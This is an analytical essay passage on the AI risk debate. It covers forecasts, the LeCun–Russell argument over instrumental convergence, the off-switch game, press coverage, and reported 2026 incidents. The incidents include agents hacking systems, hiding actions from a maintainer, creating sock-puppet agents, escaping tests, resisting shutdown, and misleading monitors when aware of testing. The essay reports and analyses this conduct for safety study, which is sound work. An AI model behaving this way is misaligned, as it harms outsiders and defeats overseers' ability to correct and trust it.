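Critics have suspected that worried people were more likely to respond, and only 15 percent of the researchers invited in 2023 took part, which leaves room for such a bias. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace answers that respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent, so activists cannot have produced the figure. This is a good reply, but it also weakens the figure as evidence, because people who have hardly considered a question may say "5 percent" to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". The surveys refute the claim that AI researchers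 see no serious danger, but they cannot establish whether the danger is 1, 5 or 20 percent.

The latest round, in December 2024, had more than 1,000 respondents. Their median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics was about 2054, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

### The forecasts in December 2026

In September 2026 AI appears to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions each with a million-dollar prize. Todd notes that formally validating the result could take several years. If the result holds, AI reached the milestone 21 months after the survey and about 28 years before its median date. By October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

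The 2016 survey's forecasts can be checked over a longer period because respondents gave dates for 32 narrower tasks and several occupations. The table lists six achievements and the year by which researchers gave each an even chance of happening.

| Achievement | Forecast in 2016 | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | Reached in 2019 |
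| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a store employee | 2022 | Not reached by that date |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | Reached by 2023 |
| Do the job of a truck driver | 2027 | Open |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | Reached in 2025 |
| Routinely choose and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2060 | Proofs reached in 2026; choice of theorems less clear |

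The Putnam competition is a yearly mathematics contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada, so difficult that the typical score is often close to zero. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best human scored 90. In 2016 the median researcher surveyed had put the chance of such a result within ten years at 5 percent. In the summer of 2026 a model from the Chinese company RedNote earned the first perfect AI score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (Chen, *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, 2026).

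The researchers had also given AI a 5 percent chance of producing publishable theorems within ten years. After OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts in October 2026, Palazzolo's *How OpenAI Beat Math* compared mathematicians' anxiety with what software engineers had felt for months. The full milestone requires an AI to come up with the theorems as well as prove them, but most of the celebrated results answered questions that people had posed.

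One surprise at odds of 20 to 1 would prove little about the forecasters. Two are stronger evidence, though a single advance in mathematical reasoning led to both. The more interesting mistake was about which tasks would be harder. Researchers expected a robot to fold laundry 28 years before an AI matched the best young mathematicians, but the mathematics came first. A forecaster could have been right about the average pace of AI and still badly wrong about which abilities would come early.

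The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is a better guide than any mathematics test to how close AI is to doing most human work. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent at first. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its model Claude Fable 5.2. The model's work still fell short on more than half of the projects, and the index covers only work that people can do at a computer, so the machine Müller and Bostrom described, one that can do most human professions, has not arrived.

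Several of the old forecasts have therefore survived. None of Etzioni's 80 fellows expected superintelligence within ten years, and it had not arrived when that period ended in March 2026. The years by which Müller and Bostrom's groups gave human-level AI a 10 percent chance have all passed without it, the outcome they considered 90 percent likely. Their even-chance dates lie between 2040 and 2050. The fellows who chose "more than 25 years" will be wrong only if superintelligence arrives before March 2041, while "never" can't be confirmed at any date, only refuted. Ng's forecast of hundreds of years has not been disproved either, but he based it on how limited AI was in 2015, and that reason no longer holds.

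Todd scored forecasts made over the previous 18 months and found that nearly everyone had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters did worse than AI experts, and only the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd included his own misses, such as a prediction that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94 percent by September. But most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

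Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found a group that did better, with mostly accurate median forecasts for tests related to AI research. Half of this group expected human-level AI by 2030, so the people who expected fast progress predicted 2025 well. But in the 1972 poll of computer scientists, the 17 percent who estimated that machines would reach adult human intelligence in 20 years were wrong.

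Experts still disagree about how soon advanced AI will arrive. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel survey from April and May that defined artificial general intelligence as a system that beats nine in ten professionals at nearly all the tasks of every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100 and, if so, expected it in 2050. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predicted that AI would probably become so good at AI research in 2027 that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up the AI.

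These forecasts are 23 years apart partly because they concern different things. An AI could take over AI research well before it beat most lawyers, accountants and managers. The panel also answered before the autumn's mathematical results. Its experts expected AI to complete software tasks of about 3.4 hours, with 80 percent reliability, by the end of 2026, and a model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

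### Early arrival and danger

If human-level AI comes sooner than researchers expected, the case for postponing safety research becomes much weaker. Ng and Etzioni both argued from the assumption that such AI was far off. So did the researchers who called Russell's problem important but not worth working on yet, at least if they thought there was plenty of time.

The early arrival of advanced AI would not show that it is dangerous. Winning a mathematics competition shows that an AI can solve hard problems, but not that it wants anything or would resist correction. Dafoe and Russell rightly insisted that Bostrom's argument did not depend on when superintelligence came, so people who fear AI cannot cite fast progress as confirmation of it. AI researchers also seem to have treated timing and danger as separate questions. Between 2016 and 2023, they moved their estimated date for machines that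 can do every task 14 years earlier, but their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome did not change.

The absence of a catastrophe so far is not strong evidence of safety either. Bostrom worried about systems powerful enough not to need people, and a system that passes the Putnam milestone may be far less powerful than that.

The date does affect how much people can do beforehand. Suppose again that a solution takes 20 years and that researchers started in earnest in 2016. They would finish in 2036, 14 years before the panel's median date for artificial general intelligence but nine years after Lifland and colleagues expect AI to take over AI research.

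## The dispute over whether AI is a tool or an agent

A late solution does harm only if capable AI systems turn out to be hard to control. In the 2010s people often debated this by asking whether AI is a tool or an agent, but that question combined two disagreements. One is whether capable systems will act as if they had goals of their own, taking steps that nobody asked for. The other is whether people will always be able to correct such systems or switch them off.

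Whether a system has goals does not determine whether people can control it. The reactor at Chernobyl had no goals, yet its operators could not stop it in time, while a sheepdog has goals and usually comes when its owner whistles. The words "as if" also avoid the question of whether a machine really wants anything. The easiest way to predict a strong chess program's next move is to assume that it is trying to win, and this works even if it has no desires.

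### The exchange of 2019

In September 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American, that a machine would have no reason to take over. They described intelligence as an adaptation, like horns or claws, that "does not generate the drive for domination". Animals want to survive because natural selection built that into their nervous systems, but AI did not evolve. LeCun and Zador noted that orangutans are very intelligent and live largely alone, and that female elephants cooperate without clear hierarchies while males fight for dominance. They concluded that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence, and worried more about AI weapons and lost jobs than about a takeover. *The Selfish Machine* points out that this reasoning would give people grounds to fear an intelligence that evolved in a distant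 galaxy, but not one they had built themselves.

Pinker had argued much the same five years earlier, and Muehlhauser had answered that a machine might seek survival and power as means to some other goal. This time Russell replied, in a Facebook thread reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He asked readers to imagine a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. There is a small chance that a human will switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that disables the human. If that chance is 1 percent, pressing the button raises the robot's success rate from 99 to 100 percent. Russell called it "a simple mathematical observation" that the best plan includes pressing the button, even though nobody gave the robot any hatred or survival instinct.

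LeCun said he understood the argument and gave five replies. Once the coffee has arrived, the robot has no further reason to protect itself, and its owner can turn it off. Designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, and rather incompetent not to leave themselves a way to add new terms to the goal later. Even a superintelligent machine would be open to physical attack, just as a virus can kill a person. Finally, he argued, a second machine built only to neutralize the first would always win if it had similar computing power, because specialized machines beat general ones.

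LeCun's first reply is true, but it doesn't address the harm the robot could do to people while fetching the coffee. His last is weaker now, since general language models outperform many of the specialized programs of 2019. His best point was about adding new terms to the goal, because engineers fix most mistakes by noticing them and changing the design. But it assumes that the machine won't stop them from doing so, which Russell disputed.

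Zador objected that attacking people is risky, because they might retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. If disabling the human brings a 5 percent chance that others will stop the coffee robot, the robot succeeds 95 times in 100 when it attacks and 99 times when it does not, so it leaves the human alone. Whether Zador's conclusion or Russell's holds depends on whether attacking is risky for the robot. Zador added that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that he also wanted to avoid a machine nobody could ever switch off.

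LeCun compared Russell's warning to saying that cars without brakes would kill people, and asked, "why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?" Russell replied that people build machines with the wrong objective all the time. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook, his employer, had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier. Russell thought this proved his point, since Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun saw nothing remarkable in the company noticing bad side effects and correcting them. Both were right about Facebook, whose engineers could correct the mistake because the harm built up slowly and the software did nothing to stop them.

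LeCun also claimed that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell offered fossil-fuel companies as a counterexample. He described them as maximizing a fixed objective, profit, and said they had begun planning for global warming five decades earlier and had outwitted everyone else. Companies are an imperfect model of a machine because they consist of people with their own desires, but they do show that something can become very dangerous without anyone designing it to be.

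Yoshua Bengio, who tried to mediate, thought the dispute came down to whether people could solve alignment. He suspected that LeCun and Zador would accept a 99.9 percent chance of success and that Russell would not. A 0.1 percent chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths.

When Bengio worried that a very capable system might foil attempts to give it a safe objective, LeCun suggested using equally capable AI to set the objective. He was thinking of a method in which one network produces images and another judges them. Bengio answered that such judges tend to be biased, and that a network trained against a fixed judge ends up producing a single output that the judge rates highly. Companies now face a similar problem when they use automatic graders to train AI.

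LeCun's strongest evidence was the state of the technology. He wrote that "essentially no AI system today is autonomous". Developers trained a system in advance, and afterward it did its task without regard to the objective. Machines that devised new strategies existed only in games and simple simulations. He thought the debaters were "arguing about the sex of angels" until somebody had a design for a system that could do more.

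By the end he thought he and Russell agreed that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update a machine's objective and must do so when bad effects appear. He thought they still disagreed about the risk that someone would accidentally build a system powerful enough to threaten humanity, with a bad objective that nobody could modify.

Alex Turner, who later reviewed the exchange in *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, doubted that it had changed many minds. He complained that the participants should have debated how likely seeking power is to be a machine's best plan. This is a fair criticism, since Russell's robot and Zador's objection together show only that it can be but need not be. Bengio did become more worried, and later joined Hinton in warning of extinction.

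### The off-switch game

Russell had already helped to produce a theoretical design for a robot that would let people switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that tries to do what is best for a human but is uncertain what that is. It can take a planned action at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the human, who knows what the action is worth, either lets it go ahead or presses the off switch.

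Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and shutting down is worth 0. If the robot waits and the human always decides correctly, the action happens only when it is good. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, so the robot does best to leave its off switch alone.

Waiting benefits the robot because the human's decision carries information. If lightning disabled the robot half the time regardless of the action's value, waiting would be worth half of −2, which is worse than shutting down. Slate Star Codex describes a hypothetical robot that starts turning its owner's dog into paperclips. When the owner lunges for the switch, the robot takes this as evidence that it has misunderstood and stays still.

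*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) works out the value of a robot acting at once and of waiting for a human to decide, for any belief about the action and any rate of human error. Let *e* be the probability that the human decides wrongly, either stopping a good action or allowing a bad one. Suppose the robot is 95 percent sure that the action is worth +10, and it is otherwise worth −20. Acting at once is then worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5. Waiting is worth 9.5 × (1 − *e*) − 1 × *e*, or 9.5 − 10.5*e*, so it is better only while *e* is below about 0.095. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of confidence.

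| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Shut down | Wait for the human | Waiting is best while *e* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 6 − 14*e* | 43% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 − 10.5*e* | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 − 10.1*e* | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 10 − 10*e* | 0% |

The surer the robot is, the fewer human mistakes it will tolerate. Sometimes this is sensible. Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues imagine a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, and think it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch. Wängberg and colleagues point out that a robot whose whole purpose is to benefit the human may still refuse to defer if it thinks the human is a poor judge of what is good.

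The robot relies on its own estimate of how likely it is to be right, and that estimate can be too high. Suppose it is 95 percent sure when it should be 60 percent sure, and the human errs 20 percent of the time. It calculates that waiting is worth 7.4 and acting 8.5, so it acts. In fact, waiting is worth 3.2 and acting −2. An overconfident robot with good goals can thus ignore people who would have saved it from a mistake.

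Making the robot uncertain about everything does not solve the problem, because it makes the robot much less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from. Customers would probably prefer a more confident machine.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that a programmer's error in the robot's model of human values can remove its reason to obey a shutdown command. For example, if the programmers never allowed for the possibility that an action is worth −20, a robot considering that action behaves as in the last row of the table. Carey would rather have obedience depend on something easier to get right, such as one small module that engineers have verified. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a more general limit on agents that maximize a single reward. No such reward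 can guarantee all five properties that an earlier paper listed for an agent that accepts correction if the agent can, among other things, tamper with its own rewards. The result leaves room for designs that do not rely on a single reward.

The game covers only one decision, and the human is the robot's only source of information. "The Off-Switch Game" acknowledges that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself.

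LeCun could cite the game as evidence that resistance to shutdown depends on a machine's design, which engineers can choose. Russell could cite the last row, because a machine that is certain of its objective has a reason to disable its off switch unless the human never makes a mistake. Neither can apply the result directly to today's language models, because developers do not build them around explicit probabilities about what people value. Only experience and experiments can show whether those models defer to people.

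### Agents that exceed their instructions

AI companies now sell the autonomous systems that LeCun said did not exist. In an AI agent, a language model chooses its own steps, runs programs, checks the results and continues until it finishes the task or gives up. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that its newest model took 30 hours to write out the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check, and that it also designed three working electronic devices. Nobody could have specified every step of such work in advance. Capable systems do act as if they had goals, at least while working on a task. They may still have no goals that outlast the task, and the goals they pursue may be the ones people gave them.

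Several incidents in 2026 showed agents pursuing an assigned goal by means that nobody had approved. In the most notorious case, hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated on a message board and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to do better on a cybersecurity test (Mills, 2026, *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*). OpenAI halted development of its models in July after the attack became public. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company halted development again in September. By then it was reviewing cases from the summer in which agents searching federal websites had exceeded their instructions. Some had found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet.

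In another case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 attempts, the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on people's ratings, described one attempt in a lecture that Field covers in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). The agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When a human maintainer got in its way, it hid what it had done, hacked the maintainer's email, and created a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the request.

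This agent behaved much like Russell's coffee robot. Nobody had made deception its goal, but a person stood in the way of the goal it did have, and deception was a way past that person. LeCun's supporters could reply that the testers had deliberately switched on internet access and that Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off, which explains how the agent could do real harm. But in 2019 LeCun had expected designers to build safeguards into the machine's objective, and this model's training did not stop it once the outer safeguards were off.

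Other incidents are less alarming. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four in which its models broke into real systems after being told that they were in a simulation with no internet connection. An outside partner had misconfigured the tests. A model that believes its target is simulated is not defying anyone, although one might want it to recognize that the target is real.

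Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. This is less reassuring than the size of the search suggests. The first stage looked for signs of internet access and flagged fewer than 2 percent of the transcripts, so in most of the others the model probably had little chance to harm outsiders. Claude itself reviewed the flagged transcripts, and an earlier search had missed the ones that contained the fourth incident.

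OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are examining tens of thousands of incidents altogether, according to Mills. Most are not known to have caused harm outside the tests, and in many, testers were trying to provoke bad behavior. Companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so a low rate can produce a large total. One Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, tried to escape from its closed test environment in 1.5 percent of runs, all of them on tasks it could not complete without escaping.

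Models have also resisted shutdown in some experiments. In Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026), Hinton gives much the same argument as Russell when asked whether Claude has a survival instinct. *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)* (2026) maintains LeCun's older view that a humanlike drive to survive is science fiction. Both views could be right, because an agent that fears nothing can still avoid shutdown in order to finish a task.

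### How well supervision works

People have so far been able to stop these systems. OpenAI paused its training twice, and the British institute no longer routinely gives models internet access in its cybersecurity tests. Agents also do much useful work under ordinary supervision, with a person setting the task and checking the result. Anthropic says its newest model helped its engineers complete software migrations that they could not otherwise have done. This record supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that companies can manage AI by limiting its permissions, monitoring it and making repairs after each failure.

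But an off switch helps only if someone knows when to press it. In the off-switch game, the robot announces its plan and the human decides before anything happens. In practice, Anthropic discovered in August an incident from January, and in late September OpenAI was still working out what its agents had done over the summer. The delays did little lasting damage because the agents did not have much power. With more powerful agents, a seven-month delay could matter a great deal.

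Tests before release should catch problems earlier, but models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. According to Anthropic documents discussed in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), in 43 percent of audit transcripts Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test and let that influence what it did. The figure was 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic did not say how much the model's behavior changed as a result.

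A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 percent of runs of a task designed to tempt it, but in only 7 percent when the prompt mentioned that the task measured behavior. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, cheated in 57 percent of runs without the mention and 53 percent with it. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, so the numbers are tentative. If they hold up, one side can point out that the newer model cheated less in both conditions, and the other that its good behavior under testing became a worse guide to its behavior elsewhere.

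Anthropic still considers a catastrophe unlikely. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that runs through all their behavior. The report also lists ways this could be wrong, including that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of catastrophic risk due to misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing the recent incidents. Because a company has an interest in giving its own product a low risk rating, the increase is more informative than the rating.

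### Warnings from people close to the work

Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported on November 24 in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. The sources said the models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading account of it for human monitors. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

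OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt it. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company denied that the problem exists.

The sources are anonymous, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter than others do, so the article cannot show how common the fear is. But these people have seen models that outsiders have not. Their testimony is better evidence of what the models do in tests than of whether a solution exists, which the insiders themselves dispute.

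Christiano had gone further that month in Toronto, warning of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems would pursue goals and "call the shots" on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen facing the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible (quoted in Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). His estimate for the next year alone was about 10 percent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

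In an interview, Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he also estimated a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year. Assuming that only such a system could take over, and that both estimates are based on the same pace of development, he must think it would do so about 30 percent of the time. He said no single approach known today has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. He hopes AI systems will find a better one, and he wants the companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models from theft.

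Christiano knows the training methods as well as anyone and had just joined OpenAI's board, so he is hard to dismiss as an outsider or an enemy of the industry. Still, his numbers are personal judgments. His main reason for concern is that developers reward models for high scores, which a model can earn by helping people or by fooling the grader. The incidents of 2026 support this diagnosis, but they are weaker evidence for a takeover. That would also require systems that can defeat a determined human response, and no agent has yet done so.

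At the same event, Hinton compared human supervision of a superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult. LeCun had answered this kind of comparison in 2019 by writing that people can directly modify a machine's objective, which no child can do to an adult. In practice, developers modify a language model by training it further, and they can't easily determine afterward which objective it has learned.

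### Observations that would change minds

People who think AI is controllable should worry more if developers find a dangerous tendency in a model, train against it, and later discover that the model has only learned to hide it. They should worry even more if an agent with an ordinary task and ordinary permissions keeps working after people tell it to stop and prevents them from stopping it, because they could no longer plausibly blame the test setup. Researchers could also test LeCun's claim about defensive machines by giving a monitoring system as much computing power as the agent it watches and counting how often the agent gets past it.

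It is harder to say what should reassure people who fear losing control, because good behavior might last only until a system gained more power, as Bostrom warned. A falling rate of incidents is therefore not enough. It would be more convincing if several generations of increasingly capable agents exceeded their instructions less and less often, whether or not they thought they were being tested. The best evidence would come from researchers who could examine a model's internal workings and correctly predict when it would deceive people or resist correction during real work.

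## How the press and famous names shaped a two-sided story

Few newspaper readers in the 2010s saw the dispute presented as a question researchers can test, such as whether an AI system resists correction. Readers were more likely to learn that Musk was worried about AI and Zuckerberg was not. They could easily conclude that the only question was whether AI was dangerous, and that famous people had answered either yes or no.

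People on both sides complained about the coverage. In *What AI researchers say about risks from AI*, Krakovna (2015) wrote that the media "relentlessly focuses" on Musk, Hawking and Gates, and pointed readers to the views of AI researchers instead. Etzioni, who thought the danger remote, complained about the news stories the following year, as Dafoe and Russell noted in their reply to him.

### What newspapers printed

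The largest study of the coverage is *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016). Ethan Fast of Stanford and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft collected the more than three million articles that the *New York Times* published between January 1986 and May 2016. They kept the paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", just over 8,000 in total.

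Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, read each paragraph for 15 cents apiece. They used five-point scales to rate how closely it concerned AI and how optimistic or pessimistic it was. They also ticked which of 15 hopes and concerns they found in it, such as better healthcare, lost jobs, or people losing control of AI.

Some of the concerns were rare, so Fast and Horvitz counted one as present if even one of three workers had ticked it. They checked this rule on paragraphs about military uses of AI, and about 80 percent of the paragraphs it picked out did express the concern. Requiring two workers to agree would have removed the mistakes but lost 41 percent of the genuine cases, because often only one worker had noticed the concern.

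Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period. The share of articles on AI that mentioned losing control of it more than tripled after the 1980s. Worries about jobs and ethics and hopes for healthcare also grew. Complaints that AI was progressing too slowly peaked in 1988 and then faded.

The tripling started from a low base. Fast and Horvitz found only 231 mentions of losing control in thirty years of coverage, or about eight a year. If the one-vote rule was wrong as often here as it was for military uses, about 45 of those were mistakes. The workers' instructions also gave Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films, as an example of the concern, so a film review could presumably count as a mention.

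The newspaper's coverage of AI began to rise steeply in late 2009. Fast and Horvitz could not say why, but they noted that the rise followed advances in neural networks and a front-page story about a meeting of computer scientists at Asilomar. The scientists, whose panel Horvitz co-chaired, were debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. AI researchers had therefore brought this fear to the front page more than four years before Hawking and Musk gave their warnings.

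To see whether the trend went beyond one newspaper, Fast and Horvitz trained a program on the workers' labels and ran it on Reddit comments about AI from 2010 to 2015. Mentions of losing control rose there too. The Reddit evidence is only partly independent, because people on the site spend much of their time discussing the news.

The study also shows how a subject with many sides can seem to have only two. In a single article, a writer might hope for better diagnoses, fear for office jobs and doubt that driverless cars would arrive soon. The scale from pessimism to optimism reduces that article to one number, which puts it on one side or the other. Fast and Horvitz could recover what the scale left out because they kept the 15 separate labels, which were missing from accounts that mentioned only optimists and pessimists.

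A much smaller Swedish study by Allen, which Galanos summarizes in a thesis discussed below, examined how 55 articles in *Svenska Dagbladet* described the technology in 2017 and 2018. Four figures recurred: the intelligent computer, robot, machine and vehicle. Allen called the effect an "AI sublime". So small a sample from one newspaper cannot represent the press, but it suggests that hopeful and fearful stories may have shared the same awe. Lanier similarly complained that AI had become a kind of religion.

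Public feelings about AI were more mixed than a two-sided story suggests. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) reports a survey of 10,005 people in eight countries and sorts their feelings about AI into the four themes of its title. The mixture varied by country. Someone can find AI both useful and worrying, and a headline about optimists and pessimists leaves that person out. Earlier polls are less helpful. Fast and Horvitz cite a 2015 poll in which one in three people thought the rise of AI threatened humanity, and write that polls showed "increasing existential fear". But they acknowledge that nobody had repeated these polls over time, and a single poll cannot show an increase.

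### Expanding experts

In *Exploring expanding expertise* (2019), Vassilis Galanos, a sociologist of technology, compiled a chronology of famous people's statements about AI in the press from 2014 to 2018 and traced their effect on government documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. He called these commentators "expanding experts". In his doctoral thesis, *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he defines an expanding expert as a scientist who uses prestige earned in one field to become a spokesperson in another. Hawking, who earned his prestige in cosmology, is the clearest case. Galanos also discusses Musk, Gates and Tegmark.

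In October 2016 a committee of the House of Commons, the European Parliament and the Executive Office of the US President each published a document on AI. The Americans wanted researchers and companies to work together, the Europeans wanted early regulation, and the British wanted to coordinate regulation with industrial development. Galanos found that the drafters of all three had consulted very few AI specialists, and that prestigious commentators with little or no AI expertise had influenced the texts. He recommended that governments bring in people who knew the technology.

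Some of the people giving warnings did know the field. *Diary of a Doomer*, a memoir of twelve years of arguing about AI risk, points out that Russell, who co-wrote the main AI textbook, was also a co-author of the newspaper article published by Hawking and three others in the spring of 2014. But Russell's part in it was easy to overlook. The article began with a new Hollywood film, *Transcendence*, and a University of Nottingham blog describes the episode as "warnings from Hawking and others".

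Influence is also hard to prove. A quotation from Hawking shows that the drafter had read him, but not that the document would have been different without him. In April 2018 the House of Lords committee on AI, which Galanos places in a later group of bodies that consulted more experts, concluded that the real risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". The Entrepreneurs Network's *Artificial Intelligence?* answered the next day by asking what sort of fantasist would fear superintelligent machines, and offered Hawking, Musk and Gates as examples. Only afterwards did it mention that a dozen AI experts had signed the same letter. This is the pattern Galanos described, although here the paper used the famous names against a committee they had not persuaded.

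AI specialists were partly absent from the debate by choice. For his thesis, Galanos interviewed 25 of them between 2017 and 2020, 19 of whom came from one collaboration between two British universities. They agreed that people like them had little say in policy but showed little wish to change that. Hawking and Musk thus filled a gap that many AI researchers had left. The researchers might not have predicted the future any better, since building AI and foreseeing its effects are different skills. In the 2016 surveys, AI researchers badly misjudged which abilities would come first.

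The names have since changed. When the House of Lords debated AI in January 2026, one member argued that it would be mad to ignore the danger because people who had built the technology, and won Nobel Prizes and Turing Awards for their work, were warning of extinction. In the transcript, Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), the speaker first cites Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's Sam Altman, then a separate letter signed by Musk. Galanos's complaint about outsiders does not apply to Hinton. But a list of impressive people is a poor substitute for their reasons, because equally impressive people disagree.

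A writer at Econlib, an economics website, was alarmed that journalists could compile one long list of really smart people who were not worried about AI and another of really smart people who thought it an existential threat. Economists are similarly divided over the minimum wage, and the writer took both disagreements to mean that nobody knows enough to say who is right. That may be so, but the two lists would look much the same if the people on them had been answering different questions, and they would leave out anyone who answered "it depends".

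### "The illusion of a bitter dispute"

Amnon Eden ran the Sapience Project, a small London think tank, and had been studying arguments about superintelligence since 2009. In *The Singularity Controversy* (2016), written for policymakers, Eden argued that "misunderstandings, misdirection, and misinformation" had created "the illusion of a bitter dispute".

The word "singularity" was part of the trouble. People used it for any coming break in history caused by superintelligence, but Eden found that it covered two different events. In one, machines far surpass people and may destroy them. In the other, people use technology to enhance their own minds and overcome disease and aging. Someone who looked forward to the second could seem to contradict someone who feared the first, even though they were discussing different events.

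Films made the problem worse, because newspapers illustrated stories about AI with the *Terminator*'s metal face and critics then refuted the film's plot, in which machines set out to exterminate humanity. Nearly all the serious writers Eden had read also rejected that plot, and worried about indifferent machines rather than hostile ones.

An American think tank called Musk and Hawking "fear-mongering luddites". Eden objected that people who made such attacks dismissed the whole debate as illegitimate instead of answering anyone's argument.

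Eden based these conclusions on experience, not a count of articles. He had helped to run two conference sessions and edit a book in which a critic answered each essay, so he had seen firsthand how people misunderstood one another. He paid for the report himself, but he was not neutral, because he set out to refute only the arguments for dismissing AI risk, and one of Bostrom's colleagues sat on his think tank's board. He also compared the controversy to the "so called 'debates' on climate change" and claimed that experts largely agreed about when human-level AI would arrive. The surveys do not support that claim, since researchers' estimates changed by decades depending on how the question was worded.

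His diagnosis explains the quarrels over killer robots better than it explains the 2019 exchange between LeCun and Russell, who understood each other fairly well by the end and still disagreed.

### Who gains from doubt, and who from fear

When people cannot agree on the arguments, they often question one another's motives. In *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* (Baum, 2018), Seth Baum, director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, asked whether companies might one day cast doubt on superintelligence as tobacco companies did on the link between smoking and cancer. He called skepticism "politicized" when its purpose is something other than understanding the subject better. Tobacco companies could delay regulation by making the science look unsettled, without proving that cigarettes were safe.

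Baum thought the method could work even better for AI. Much of the relevant expertise belongs to the people who build the technology, whereas tobacco farmers were not the ones studying cancer. Nobody can do a decisive experiment on a machine that does not exist. Some of the companies concerned also own the search engines and social networks where people would look for an answer.

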